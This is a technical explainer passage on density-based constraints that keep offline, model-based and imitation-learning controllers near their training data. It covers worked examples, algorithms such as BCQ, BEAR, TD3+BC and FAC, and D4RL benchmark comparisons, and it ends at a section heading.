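# Single-step density constraints in offline reinforcement learning, model-based reinforcement learning and imitation learning

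## How learned controllers exploit errors outside their data

A single-step density constraint is a rule that keeps a learned controller close to the data it was trained on. At each step, software estimates how common the current state or proposed action was in that data, and forbids or penalises it if the estimate falls below a chosen level. Researchers use such constraints in offline reinforcement learning, model-based reinforcement learning and imitation learning. All three build controllers from recordings, for uses such as robots, vehicles and medical dosing, and these controllers can fail badly in situations the recordings do not cover. The constraints are simple and common, but researchers disagree about whether they are enough, mainly because a step that looks ordinary can lead to an unusual state.

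### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning treats control as a sequence of time steps. At each step the system is in some state s (for a car, its position and speed) and the controller takes an action a (a turn of the wheel). The dynamics, T(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each next state s′. A numerical reward, r(s, a), scores the step. The controller chooses actions according to its policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. A sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory.

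The return of a trajectory is the sum of its discounted rewards. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value. Researchers often call 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 in this case, the effective horizon, or roughly the number of steps that matter.

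The value function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Many learning algorithms estimate it without waiting for whole trajectories. They use the Bellman backup, which sets the value of a step to its reward plus the discounted value of the next step:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ × the average of Q(s′, a′)

The average runs over the next states s′ that the dynamics produce and the next actions a′ that the policy picks. Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, instead uses the next action with the highest estimated value. The backup lets an algorithm learn from scattered single steps, but it also bases each estimate on another estimate. If the reward is 1, the discount is 0.9 and the next step is truly worth 10, the backup gives 10. If the next step is wrongly estimated at 20, the backup gives 19, so nine tenths of the error moves back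 one step.

### Three ways to learn from recorded data

In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm learns from a fixed dataset and cannot collect more data. The behaviour policy is whatever collected the data, perhaps a group of doctors or an older robot program, and its exact form is often unknown. In their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trace the main difficulty to "what if" questions. A policy that only copies the recorded behaviour cannot improve on it, so the learned policy has to act differently, and the algorithm has to judge the result without trying it. Distribution shift is the difference between the states and actions in the training data and those the controller meets when it acts.

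Model-based reinforcement learning fits a model of the dynamics to data, then uses the model to train a policy or to plan directly. In model-predictive control, a common form of planning, the controller uses the model to compare sequences of actions a few steps long. It takes the first action of the best sequence, observes the state the system actually reaches, and plans again from there. Some model-based systems keep collecting data as they run, while others work offline.

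Imitation learning starts from expert demonstrations and needs no reward. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains a policy to predict the expert's action from the state. Its characteristic problem is drift rather than the exploitation of overestimates, since it does not search for the action with the highest estimate. A small mistake takes the controller slightly off the expert's path, where its predictions are worse, and further mistakes follow. The demonstrations contain few examples of recovery because experts seldom need to recover. A good driver, for example, rarely has to steer back from the verge.

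### Why the best-looking action disappoints

Controllers that maximise an estimate face model exploitation as well as drift. Model exploitation means choosing actions because a learned model, value estimate or reward model wrongly rates them highly. Ordinary noise and a search for the maximum are enough to cause it.

Suppose a controller has ten actions, each with a true value of exactly 0, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. The errors in its estimates are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so each estimate is right on average. The highest estimate nevertheless exceeds the true value by about 1.54 on average. Ben-Haim (2019) works through this example, which comes from the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler, in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The figure is 0.56 with two actions and 0.85 with three, and it grows more and more slowly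 as actions are added. The estimate for the chosen action is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best action, which is right on average. The chosen action's true value cannot exceed the best action's, so on average its estimate is at least as high as its true value.

Real differences between the options weaken the effect, but slowly. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an average overrating of 0.54 for three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, correcting the 0.22 in their original paper. The average falls to 0.07 when the gaps reach three standard deviations. Correlated errors also weaken the effect, since a shared error shifts every option's estimate by the same amount.

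A learned controller moves away from its data because its errors are larger for unfamiliar actions. Suppose all ten actions again have a true value of 0, but five are familiar, with errors a tenth as large as before, and five are unfamiliar, with errors of the original size. An unfamiliar action then has the highest estimate about 95% of the time. The unfamiliar actions are no better than the familiar ones, but their estimates vary more, so taking the maximum favors them.

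Q-learning performs this search for the highest-valued action in every backup. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) fitted curves to exact, noise-free samples of the values of ten equally good actions. The highest of the ten curves lay above the true value almost everywhere, and the fits were worse where the samples were farther apart. A more flexible curve passed through all its samples but was less accurate between them. On Atari games, DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, consistently overestimated its returns, and in two extreme cases its scores dropped as the overestimation began. An equal overestimate for every action would leave the ranking of actions unchanged, but these errors differ between actions, and backups carry them to earlier states. The paper proposes Double DQN, in which one network selects the action and another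 evaluates it. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes this as a partial remedy.

A controller that can keep acting can also correct an overrated action by trying it, getting a poor result and lowering the estimate. Offline learning prevents this correction. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which an algorithm trained a policy against a learned Q-function, using only stored data from a simulated running robot. The true return rose at first, then fell sharply as training continued. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall, which suggests a cause other than ordinary overfitting to a small sample. In this kind of training, only the actions can be unfamiliar, because the backup uses states from the dataset. The policy encounters unfamiliar states later, when it runs.

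When a controller plans with a learned dynamics model, the search favours action sequences for which the model wrongly predicts profitable next states. *MOPO* (2020) introduced a model-based offline method that starts from the observation that models become less accurate farther from the behaviour data. *RENEW* (2026) treats this exploitation of model errors as the form that distribution shift takes in this setting.

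In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford give the idea a formal definition. A model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another while the true dynamics rank them the other way round. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that such reversals exist whenever the set of candidate policies is rich enough, unless the model ranks all policies as the true dynamics do or one of the two values them all equally. A reversal may be tiny, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. The more useful part of the work concerns reversals larger than some tolerance ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, and with δ for the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities (measured as total variation distance, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap), no such reversal can occur while the effective horizon is at most

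H = ½ × (1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ))

With a tolerance of ε = 1, the maximum reward for a single step, and a model error of δ = 0.01, the guaranteed horizon H is 11 steps. Cutting the error to 0.0001 raises H to 101, so a model a hundred times as accurate supports planning only about nine times as far. δ is the worst-case error over all states and actions, including those absent from the data, where no observations limit the error. As δ approaches 1, the guaranteed horizon shrinks to 1 + ε, which is barely more than one step when the tolerance is small.

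Exploitation can be mild. *Dream-MPC* (2026) finds small differences between the predicted and actual returns of a model-predictive controller, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper tentatively attributes this to a short prediction horizon and replanning at each step. The detailed comparison covers only one task, a simulated swing-up.

### Density as a measure of familiarity

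If errors grow with distance from the data, an obvious response is to stay near the data. When engineers cannot estimate the model's uncertainty, *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) suggests that they model the distribution of the training data and confine the optimisation to it.

A density model is a learned estimate of how probable a state, an action or a state-action pair is under the training data. For continuous quantities such as speed or torque, the output is a density, which can exceed 1 and depends on the units, so its values are mainly useful for comparison. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) uses the negative log-density, E(s, a) = −log P(s, a), which is low for familiar pairs and high for unfamiliar ones. A density of 0.01 gives about 4.6, and a density of 0.0001 gives about 9.2. The designer chooses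 a density threshold c, and pairs with an estimated density above c are in-distribution while those below it are out-of-distribution.

Four kinds of estimator are common:

- Kernel density estimation places a small bump of probability on each data point and adds up the bumps.
- A variational autoencoder compresses each data point to a short code and reconstructs it, and its training yields a lower bound on the log-density.
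- A normalising flow turns a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, into the data distribution through reversible steps, which allows an exact calculation of the model's density.
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data in small steps and gives an approximate density at the price of extra computation.

Density is only a proxy for accuracy. Kang and colleagues say that an in-distribution input does not guarantee an accurate prediction, and that they use a density condition because it is simple and widespread. In the curve-fitting experiment by van Hasselt and colleagues, curves that were too stiff missed the true values even at the sampled points, although the data had no noise. Where the dynamics are simple, a model may also predict well in a region with no data, and a density limit will then keep the controller out for no benefit. The density estimate itself can also be wrong.

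### Four quantities a limit can restrict

"Staying near the data" can mean several things. Take a warehouse vehicle whose data come from human drivers.

A designer can require actions to be likely given the state under π_β(a | s), where π_β is the behaviour policy. This rules out full speed in an aisle where everyone drove slowly, but it doesn't account for how often anyone was in that aisle. The joint density of state and action accounts for this because it is the state's density multiplied by the action's density in that state. A slow, ordinary turn in a corner that drivers hardly ever entered therefore satisfies a constraint on the action alone but can violate one on the joint density.

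How often a controller visits each state depends on its whole policy. Researchers usually express this through the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state and action. If every driver in the data crossed the loading bay once a shift, a policy that parks the vehicle there all day would visit only states in the data, but in very different proportions.

The likelihood of a whole trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its starting state and of every action and transition after it. Suppose drivers turned left at one junction in five, independently each time. A rule that allows any action with a probability of at least 10% would allow every left turn. But ten left turns in a row had a probability of about one in ten million, compared with about one in nine for ten of the usual turns. Because these products shrink as trajectories get longer, likelihoods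 can be compared fairly only between trajectories of similar length.

Limits on the action probability or the joint density are single-step density constraints because the controller can check them using only the current state and a proposed action. Limits on visit frequencies or whole trajectories also depend on later steps, so checking them requires a way to predict those steps.

### How far ahead a limit must look

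Methods that limit only individual actions assume that a controller which stays close to the behaviour policy at every step cannot drift far from the states that policy visits. Levine and colleagues cite a result that if the policy's divergence from the behaviour policy is at most ε, the divergence between the states the two policies visit is at most of the order of ε/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, that multiplies ε by 10,000. They call the bound very loose in practice but think it suggests that limiting the policy can help. They also warn that a policy close to a mediocre behaviour policy may be mediocre too.

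Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, argues that single-step density constraints are "greedy", like a drone that flies straight because the space just ahead is clear and reaches a tree too late to turn. Kang argues that a constraint should account for every future step. Lyapunov density models do this by giving the highest density level the system can stay above from then on. Kang concedes that such a model is learned from the same limited data and can itself suffer from distribution shift. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often real systems reach states that look safe but make later failure unavoidable, and whether a forecast learned from the data is accurate enough to reveal those states in time.

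## Limiting the next action to what the data show

An offline algorithm takes its states from the dataset, where each record is a transition (s, a, r, s′) consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The learned policy supplies only the next action a′ in the backup, so limiting that action alone deals with unfamiliar inputs during training without predicting where the system will go.

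Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, describe how an error at that point spreads. Let ζ_k be the total error in Q after k rounds of training and δ_k the new error that round k introduces. Then

ζ_k(s, a) ≤ δ_k(s, a) + γ × the maximum over a′ of the average of ζ_(k−1)(s′, a′)

If every new error is at most δ, the total error settles at or below δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ at γ = 0.99. Training directly reduces new errors only at recorded pairs, so an unrestricted search over a′ can select actions whose errors training never directly reduced. Limiting the search to familiar actions keeps δ small. This explanation can be tested with data from a random policy, in which no action is unfamiliar. Kumar and colleagues found that an unrestricted algorithm often did well on random data and degraded much more on data from more focused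 policies.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, trained two copies of one algorithm on the same growing dataset from a simulated hopping robot. Only one copy chose the actions that produced the data, so only that copy could correct its own overestimates of value. The other copy did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged.

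For deterministic systems with finitely many states, Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that a policy that takes only recorded actions in recorded states can be evaluated without error. Q-learning under this restriction matches or outperforms the behaviour policy from any state in the data. The proof requires the data to include an action from every recorded next state, unless the trajectory ends there. Data collected as whole trajectories meet this requirement. Under these conditions, limiting each action also keeps the policy in recorded states at later steps, because a recorded action leads to a recorded state, where the same limit applies.

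Practical problems seldom meet these conditions. If outcomes are random, the recorded outcomes may not reflect the true probabilities, and an exact evaluation may need infinite data. If states are continuous, a controller rarely reaches exactly the same state twice. Algorithms then have to check whether an action is similar to what the data contain, instead of whether it was recorded, and they differ mainly in how they measure similarity.

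### Ways to hold a policy near recorded actions

Fujimoto and colleagues' own approximation is batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ). It trains a variational autoencoder G to generate actions like those recorded in a given state. To choose an action in state s, BCQ draws n candidates from G(s), lets another network ξ shift each one slightly, and takes the candidate with the highest estimated value:

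π(s) = the aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ) with the highest Q(s, aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ)), with every shift between −Φ and Φ

BCQ is equivalent to behavioural cloning if it draws only one candidate action and does not shift it, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning as the number of draws and the range of allowed shifts become very large. In one test, the data came from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. BCQ clearly outperformed this noisy demonstrator, so it can do more than copy the data.

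Kumar and colleagues thought that BCQ still stayed too close to the behaviour policy. Their algorithm, bootstrapping error accumulation reduction (BEAR), aims to allow any action that the behaviour policy takes with non-negligible probability. It compares a few actions x from the learned policy with a few actions y from the data, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k(x, x′) − 2 × average k(x, y) + average k(y, y′)

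The kernel k measures how similar two actions are, for example from 1 for identical actions to near 0 for distant ones. The three averages cancel when the two groups overlap completely. When the groups are far apart, the middle average is near zero, so the discrepancy is large. BEAR maximises the lowest of several value estimates while keeping the average discrepancy at or below 0.05.

With many samples, MMD would penalise a policy that always chose one of several permitted actions, because the policy's distribution would differ from the data's. BEAR avoids much of this penalty by estimating MMD from only four or five samples. In simulations with small samples, Kumar and colleagues found that the MMD from the data was similar to the MMD from a uniform distribution over the data's support. They have numerical evidence for using few samples but no proof, and they leave a theoretically robust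 method to future work.

*Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) put several of these ideas into one framework, behaviour-regularised actor-critic (BRAC). An actor-critic algorithm trains a critic, which estimates Q, and an actor, which is the policy. BRAC subtracts a penalty αD, where D measures the divergence between the policy's action probabilities and the behaviour policy's. *FOCAL* (2020) writes out the version that puts the penalty into the backup:

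r + γ × [Q(s′, a′) − αD(π(· | s′), π_β(· | s′))]

This version includes the penalty in the backup, which passes values to earlier steps, so deviations that the policy will make later lower the value of the current action. The simpler version applies the penalty only to the actor. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* treats the choice of divergence D as a separate design decision. A common option is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_β) over the learned policy's own actions. *BRAC+* (2021) proves that value estimates can still diverge when the policy update includes such a penalty, and adds a further penalty on the critic's gradient.

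TD3+BC is simpler still. TD3 is an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions that uses the lower of two value estimates, and BC stands for behavioural cloning. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Scott Fujimoto and Shixiang Gu, added a single term to the actor's loss. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the result as

−λQ(s, π(s)) + ‖π(s) − a‖²

where a is the recorded action. The implementation in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) divides Q by its average size in each batch, so multiplying every reward by ten doesn't weaken the pull towards the data. Fujimoto and Gu reported that TD3+BC matched the best methods of the time with less than half the computation.

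Squared distance works badly as a penalty when the data contain several good choices. Suppose half the drivers of a warehouse vehicle passed a pillar on the left (−1) and half on the right (+1). Steering straight at the pillar (0), which no driver did, gets the lowest penalty because its average squared distance from the recorded actions is 1, compared with 2 for passing on either side.

A density penalty can avoid this, because a density estimate can be high on both sides of the pillar and low in the middle. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced one such algorithm, SPOT, which first trains a variational autoencoder on the recorded actions and uses the autoencoder's lower bound as an estimate of log π_β(a | s). The actor then maximises its estimated value plus a weight λ times this log-density.

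### Three actions and one wrong estimate

A small example shows how much depends on the form of the limit. When BRAC uses the KL divergence, the policy that maximises the average of Q minus α times the divergence has an exact form:

π(a | s) ∝ π_β(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a)/α)

Suppose a state has three possible actions. The critic estimates the values of the first two correctly but gives the third a value of 20 when its true value is 0.

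| Action | Behaviour probability | Estimated value | Policy at α = 2 | Policy at α = 10 | Best action above a threshold of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.89 | 1 | 0.7% | 80.5% | 0% |
| Second | 0.10 | 5 | 0.5% | 13.5% | 100% |
| Third | 0.01 | 20 (wrong) | 98.8% | 6.0% | 0% |

At α = 2, the policy almost always takes the worthless third action, which the behaviour policy took only 1% of the time. At α = 10, the penalty limits the error, but the policy's true average value is only 1.48, compared with 1.39 for the behaviour policy. With a support constraint at a threshold of 0.05, the third action is excluded and the policy takes the second, which is worth 5.

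Tuning a SPOT-style penalty doesn't make the policy choose the second action here. If the policy takes the action with the highest Q + λ log π_β, it picks the third for any λ below about 4.23 and the first for any λ above it. Had the wrong estimate been 9 instead of 20, the policy would have picked the second action only for λ between about 1.74 and 1.83. Under a gradual penalty, a large enough overestimate can outweigh any degree of rarity, while a threshold excludes rare actions regardless of their estimates.

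BCQ has no explicit threshold, but its number of draws has a similar role. Without any shifts, a perfect generator would produce the third action at least once about 10% of the time with 10 draws, and about 63% of the time with 100 draws. BCQ would choose that action whenever it was among the draws.

How well the threshold works depends on where the designer sets it. At 0.005 it would allow the third action, and at 0.2 it would leave only the first. If the third action really were worth 20, a threshold of 0.05 would lose most of the available value by excluding it. The designer can't tell from the behaviour probabilities alone whether a rare action is good or bad.

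### Four types of action constraint

Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, sort these methods by the set of choices that each leaves open:

- A density constraint keeps the policy's action probabilities close to the behaviour policy's: D(π, π_β) ≤ ε. BRAC and TD3+BC are examples.
- A support constraint allows any action for which π_β(a | s) > ε. Mao and colleagues put BCQ, BEAR and SPOT in this group.
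- A sample constraint allows the backup to use only actions recorded in that state. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) works this way.
- A neighbourhood constraint allows any action within a distance ε of one recorded in that state.

A density constraint in this scheme compares two whole distributions, while a single-step density constraint tests the current state or action, as the support constraint does. Researchers can also disagree about which category a method belongs to. Kumar and colleagues describe BCQ as implicitly matching the behaviour distribution, but Mao and colleagues classify it as a support method.

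Mao and colleagues see a drawback in each of the three older types of constraint. Density constraints tie the policy to the overall quality of the behaviour policy, and sample constraints rule out better actions that are missing from the data. Support constraints are the least restrictive, but they usually need an accurate model of the behaviour policy. The neighbourhood constraint is meant to approximate the support without such a model.

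Adaptive neighbourhood-constrained Q-learning (ANQ) gives each recorded action its own search radius, ε × exp(−αA(s, a)). The advantage A is the action's estimated value minus the estimated value of the state. With α = 1, an advantage of 1 shrinks the radius to about 0.37ε, and an advantage of −1 widens it to about 2.7ε. ANQ therefore searches further around poor actions, where there is more to gain, than around good ones.

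Training has three parts. One network learns to adjust each recorded action to raise its estimated value, with a penalty on large changes. A second network estimates the highest value among the improved actions by expectile regression, which counts underestimates more heavily than overestimates (nine times as heavily at an expectile of 0.9) and so moves the estimate towards the top of the range. The backup uses that estimate as the value of the next state. Finally, the policy learns to imitate the improved actions, with more weight on those with higher advantages.

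Mao and colleagues prove that the neighbourhoods come within a distance ε of the true support if the data contain enough independent actions from the same state. The number required grows at least as fast as (2/ε)^d for d-dimensional actions, so with six dimensions, halving ε multiplies that number by at least 64. Datasets with continuous states usually contain only one action per state, so the theorem is better evidence for the idea than for the algorithm's accuracy. In more direct tests, performance rose and then fell as the neighbourhoods' radius grew, and the value estimates diverged in some runs.

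### Moving between the types

The choice of constraint need not be fixed in advance. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, derive a family of policies with one extra parameter, λ:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/α) × π_β(a | s)^(λ/α)

Setting λ = α gives the KL policy from the three-action example. Setting λ = 0 removes the behaviour probabilities from the formula, though they must still be above zero. A very large λ makes the policy choose common actions almost regardless of their value. In the example with α = 10, the third action's probability is about 73% at λ = 0 and 6% at λ = 10. At λ = 30, the first action's probability is 99.8%.

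Han and colleagues call the case λ = 0 a support constraint, but it would not exclude the third action, whose probability of 0.01 is above zero. Mao and colleagues' definition has a positive threshold, and in this example only that threshold excludes the action.

Han and colleagues' algorithm, automatic constraint policy optimisation (ACPO), adjusts λ during training. It raises λ when the average log-probability of the policy's actions under the behaviour policy falls below a target, and lowers λ when the average is above the target. In their experiments, λ often rose early and fell later. They think this happens because early value estimates are less accurate, so the policy needs a tighter limit. On the six datasets they used for the comparison, adapting λ worked better than fixing it at values for cloning, KL regularisation or support constraints.

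The designer still has to choose the target. ACPO also applies the target to an average over the dataset's states, so a policy can offset very unusual actions in a few states with common ones elsewhere. A limit at every state would prevent this, but Han and colleagues consider it impractical because it could require infinitely many constraints.

### Using the density in both networks

*Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chae, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a normalising flow to estimate the behaviour policy. In a test with four separate clusters of actions, a single bell curve put its peak in the empty space between them. A diffusion model with 50 steps generated realistic actions, but its density estimate barely separated the clusters. The flow generated realistic actions and also separated the clusters well.

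Flow Actor-Critic (FAC) uses this density to decide where to distrust the critic. It lowers the estimated value of the policy's actions in proportion to a weight

w(s, a) = max(0, 1 − π̂_β(a | s)/ε)

where π̂_β is the estimated behaviour density and ε is a threshold set from the data. With ε = 0.05, the weight in the three-action example is 0 for the first two actions and 0.8 for the third. The critic would leave the two familiar actions alone and push down the wrong estimate. FAC also penalises the squared distance between the actor's action and one that the flow generates from the same random input. This avoids the averaging problem at the pillar, because some random inputs lead to the left and others to the right.

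Chae and colleagues tested whether FAC's critic penalty adds any benefit. They sampled up to 50 candidate actions from the trained policy and executed the one with the highest estimated value, which makes overestimated actions more likely to be chosen. Flow Q-learning (FQL), which limits the actor but leaves the critic unpenalised, performed much worse as the number of candidates grew, while FAC's performance remained steady. A policy limited only through the actor can therefore still produce actions whose value the critic overestimates.

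### Benchmark results

Most of these papers use D4RL, a benchmark of fixed datasets that scales scores so that 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert. Nine of its locomotion datasets cover three simulated robots, each with three sources of data: a partly trained policy, the stored experience from its training, and a mixture of partly trained and expert behaviour. In the six AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot must reach a goal by joining pieces of recorded routes, and is rewarded only for success. The averages below come from the published scores for each task.

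| Method | Locomotion, nine datasets | AntMaze, six datasets | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAR | 34.3 | 23.7 | Mao and colleagues |
| BCQ | 72.0 | 23.8 | Mao and colleagues |
| TD3+BC | 75.3 | 20.0 | Mao and colleagues |
| IQL | 76.9 | 65.4 | Mao and colleagues |
| SPOT | 85.9 | 59.9 | Mao and colleagues |
| ANQ | 89.8 | 73.6 | Mao and colleagues |
| ACPO | 89.2 | 72.0 | Han and colleagues |
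| FAC | 88.2 | 90.5 | Chae and colleagues |

The three newest methods score within two points of one another on locomotion, which is too close to rank them. Chae and colleagues list a locomotion average of 90.9 for EPQ, an older method with a much simpler policy. Scores for the same method also vary between papers. TD3+BC averages 20.0 on AntMaze in Mao and colleagues' table and 27.3 in Han and colleagues', while BCQ averages 72.0 and 66.9 on locomotion in the same two tables. Kumar and colleagues found in 2019 that BEAR beat BCQ by a wide margin on medium-quality data, but BCQ is far ahead in the later table. Differences in datasets, code and tuning can evidently affect scores more than the choice between two constraints.

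The gaps between methods are larger on AntMaze. BCQ and TD3+BC scored close to zero in the medium and large mazes, while ANQ averaged 56.0 in the two large ones. FAC has the highest score in the table, 90.5, but FQL reaches 83.5 in Chae and colleagues' tests. Much of FAC's advantage over ANQ may therefore come from its more flexible policy rather than from the penalty on its critic.

The penalty appears to matter more on OGBench, a newer and harder benchmark. FAC averaged 60.3 over 50 tasks, compared with 43.6 for FQL. On one set of puzzles based on the game Lights Out, FAC scored 100 and FQL 29.6. Chae and colleagues tuned the strengths of FAC's two penalties, so someone who can't test policies before deploying them might not get the same results.

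Han and colleagues also used NeoRL2, whose seven datasets simulate problems in industry, nuclear fusion and healthcare, with delays and limited data. ACPO averaged 73.2, TD3+BC 64.1 and the recorded behaviour 60.9. ACPO scored highest on four of the seven datasets. On a simulated running robot with safety requirements, none of the methods matched the recorded behaviour.

BCQ, BEAR and BRAC now matter mainly as the origins of later methods, but TD3+BC has lasted better. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls it a de facto standard baseline and extends it into ReBRAC by adding later design choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still presents it as simple and strong. TD3+BC fails in the larger mazes, but it was the strongest of the older methods on NeoRL2.

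### Whether action limits are too conservative

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Imagination-Limited Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that policy constraints keep a controller near the behaviour policy and so hold it back, especially when the data come from a poor policy. Mao and colleagues give this objection a mathematical form for density constraints. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max and the KL divergence is at most 2ε, the policy's return exceeds the behaviour policy's by no more than

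2R_max × √ε/(1 − γ)²

This bound on improvement is very loose. At γ = 0.99, it is smaller than the highest possible return only if ε is below 0.000025. It shows that an extremely tight density constraint prevents large gains, but it gives little information about the constraints people use in practice.

An action limit can be defended because it need not force the learned policy to match how often the behaviour policy took each action. Kumar and colleagues point out that if the behaviour policy is nearly uniform, matching its distribution makes the learned policy nearly random, even when the data contain enough information to learn a good policy. A support constraint lets the learned policy always take the best action among those the data support. In the three-action example, always taking the second action produces a KL divergence of 2.3, so a density constraint with a limit of 1 would forbid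 it. The support constraint permits it because the behaviour policy took that action 10% of the time.

Some experiments support this defence. When Kumar and colleagues replaced BEAR's MMD constraint with a KL constraint, performance fell on data of medium quality, even after they tuned the KL version by hand. On three datasets of random behaviour, Mao and colleagues report average scores of 7.0 for TD3+BC, 17.1 for SPOT and 22.4 for ANQ. The algorithms with looser constraints did better on this poor data, although all three scores are far below expert level and the algorithms also differ in other ways.

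Support constraints still reject good actions that are too rare in the data. To keep some optimism about such actions, Liu and colleagues use a dynamics model to estimate an unsupported action's value one step ahead, then cap the estimate near the highest value among supported actions. If the third action in the example counted as unsupported, its estimate of 20 would fall to about 5. The cap prevents extreme overestimates, but it also keeps a rare action from being valued much above the best supported one. When a rare action really is better, the recorded data offer little evidence of it.

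### From recorded states to the controller's own

All these limits condition on the current state, but a deployed controller reaches that state through its own earlier actions. Choosing the 10% action at every step can lead to states that are rare in the data, where there is little evidence for setting an action limit.

Theoretical results on limiting actions already include this dependence on states. Kumar and colleagues' error bound for support constraints has a factor that grows as the data include fewer examples of the rarest state that the permitted actions can reach. In Han and colleagues' guarantee, one term assumes that the learned policy visits the same states as the behaviour policy and grows with 1/(1 − γ), while a second term accounts for the change in states and grows with 1/(1 − γ)².

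From the start, Fujimoto and colleagues wanted actions to resemble the data and to lead to states where familiar data exist. BCQ pursues the second aim indirectly. Its backup gives more weight to the lower of two value estimates, which lowers the value of states with scarce data, where the estimates tend to disagree. Fujimoto and colleagues gave priority to the first aim because no estimate of a future state is reliable without data on the action that leads there.

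Kumar and colleagues add that action limits can be stricter than necessary. Methods that limit the distribution of states directly may allow more freedom, especially when several different policies collected the data. An action that is rare in one state may lead to a state that the data cover well, but a limit based only on the action's probability would still exclude it.

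## Penalising unfamiliar states and actions in value estimates

A learning algorithm can account for where an action leads without the controller having to predict future states at run time. The algorithm tests how familiar each state-action pair is and lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar pairs. The Bellman backup then lowers the values of earlier pairs that lead to them. On this view, a single-step test is enough as long as its result enters the value function.

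Suppose a warehouse vehicle's route reaches an unfamiliar state-action pair in four steps, and that pair has a penalty of 10. At a discount of γ = 0.99, the penalty lowers the value of the current step by 10 × 0.99⁴, or about 9.6. A check on the next step alone would miss this, because that step is familiar. The trained controller only has to pick the action with the highest value, because the values already include the penalty.

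The backup also accounts for ways to avoid trouble, so trouble that the controller can avoid with a small loss lowers the value much less than trouble it can't avoid. If the vehicle could turn off the route three steps ahead and lose 3 by doing so, the best plan would lose 3 × 0.99³, or about 2.9, instead of 9.6.

The same penalty lowers the value estimate by only about 0.07 if it is 500 steps ahead, and by about 0.1 if there is a 1% chance of incurring it in four steps. A large enough reward on the same route can outweigh it. These trade-offs are reasonable if the penalty represents a likely error in the estimated return, but less so if it represents a crash.

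BRAC already puts a penalty on unusual actions into its backup. Other methods extend the idea to unfamiliar states.

### Common actions in rare states

*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) argues that an action's probability is the wrong thing to test when the state itself is rare. Suppose 10,000 hospital records contain one condition only three times, and the doctors gave the same drug each time. The drug's estimated probability in that state is 100%, so even a very strict limit on action probability permits it. If all three patients happened to recover, the drug's estimated value will be too high, and the backup will pass the error to the value estimates of every earlier decision that can lead to the condition.

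The joint probability of the condition and the drug is only 0.0003, which shows how little evidence there is. Liu and colleagues therefore filter pairs by their estimated joint density, μ̂(s, a):

ζ(s, a) = 1 if μ̂(s, a) ≥ b, and 0 otherwise

The designer chooses the threshold b. Liu and colleagues call their algorithms marginalised behaviour supported (MBS), and the Q-learning version uses this backup:

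Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ × the average over s′ of the maximum over a′ of ζ(s′, a′) × Q(s′, a′)

A second version, based on policy iteration, replaces the maximum with an average over the current policy's actions. Both versions also apply the filter when they choose the final policy.

The multiplication gives every pair that fails the test a value of zero. Liu and colleagues assume that true values lie between 0 and some maximum V_max, so zero is the most pessimistic value possible. If a familiar action instead had a value of −5, an unfamiliar action set to zero would look better, and the filter would push the controller away from the data. A designer with negative rewards has to rescale them first or choose a lower default value.

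The filter also affects earlier decisions. Suppose 10,000 patients start with the same condition, and at each of three decisions one in ten receives the less usual drug. An action limit with a 5% threshold permits that drug every time. But only ten patients received it three times in a row, and suppose they were lucky, so the third dose has an estimated value of 50. The usual drug at that point has 90 records and a value of 10.

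There are no rewards before the third decision, so with only the action limit, the backup values the first unusual dose at 50 × 0.99², or about 49. A filter that requires at least 50 records rejects the third unusual dose, so the backup uses the usual drug's value at that decision instead, which lowers the first unusual dose's value to 9.8. If the usual drug is worth 12 at the first decision, only the algorithm with the filter chooses it.

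### Concentrability and the guarantee

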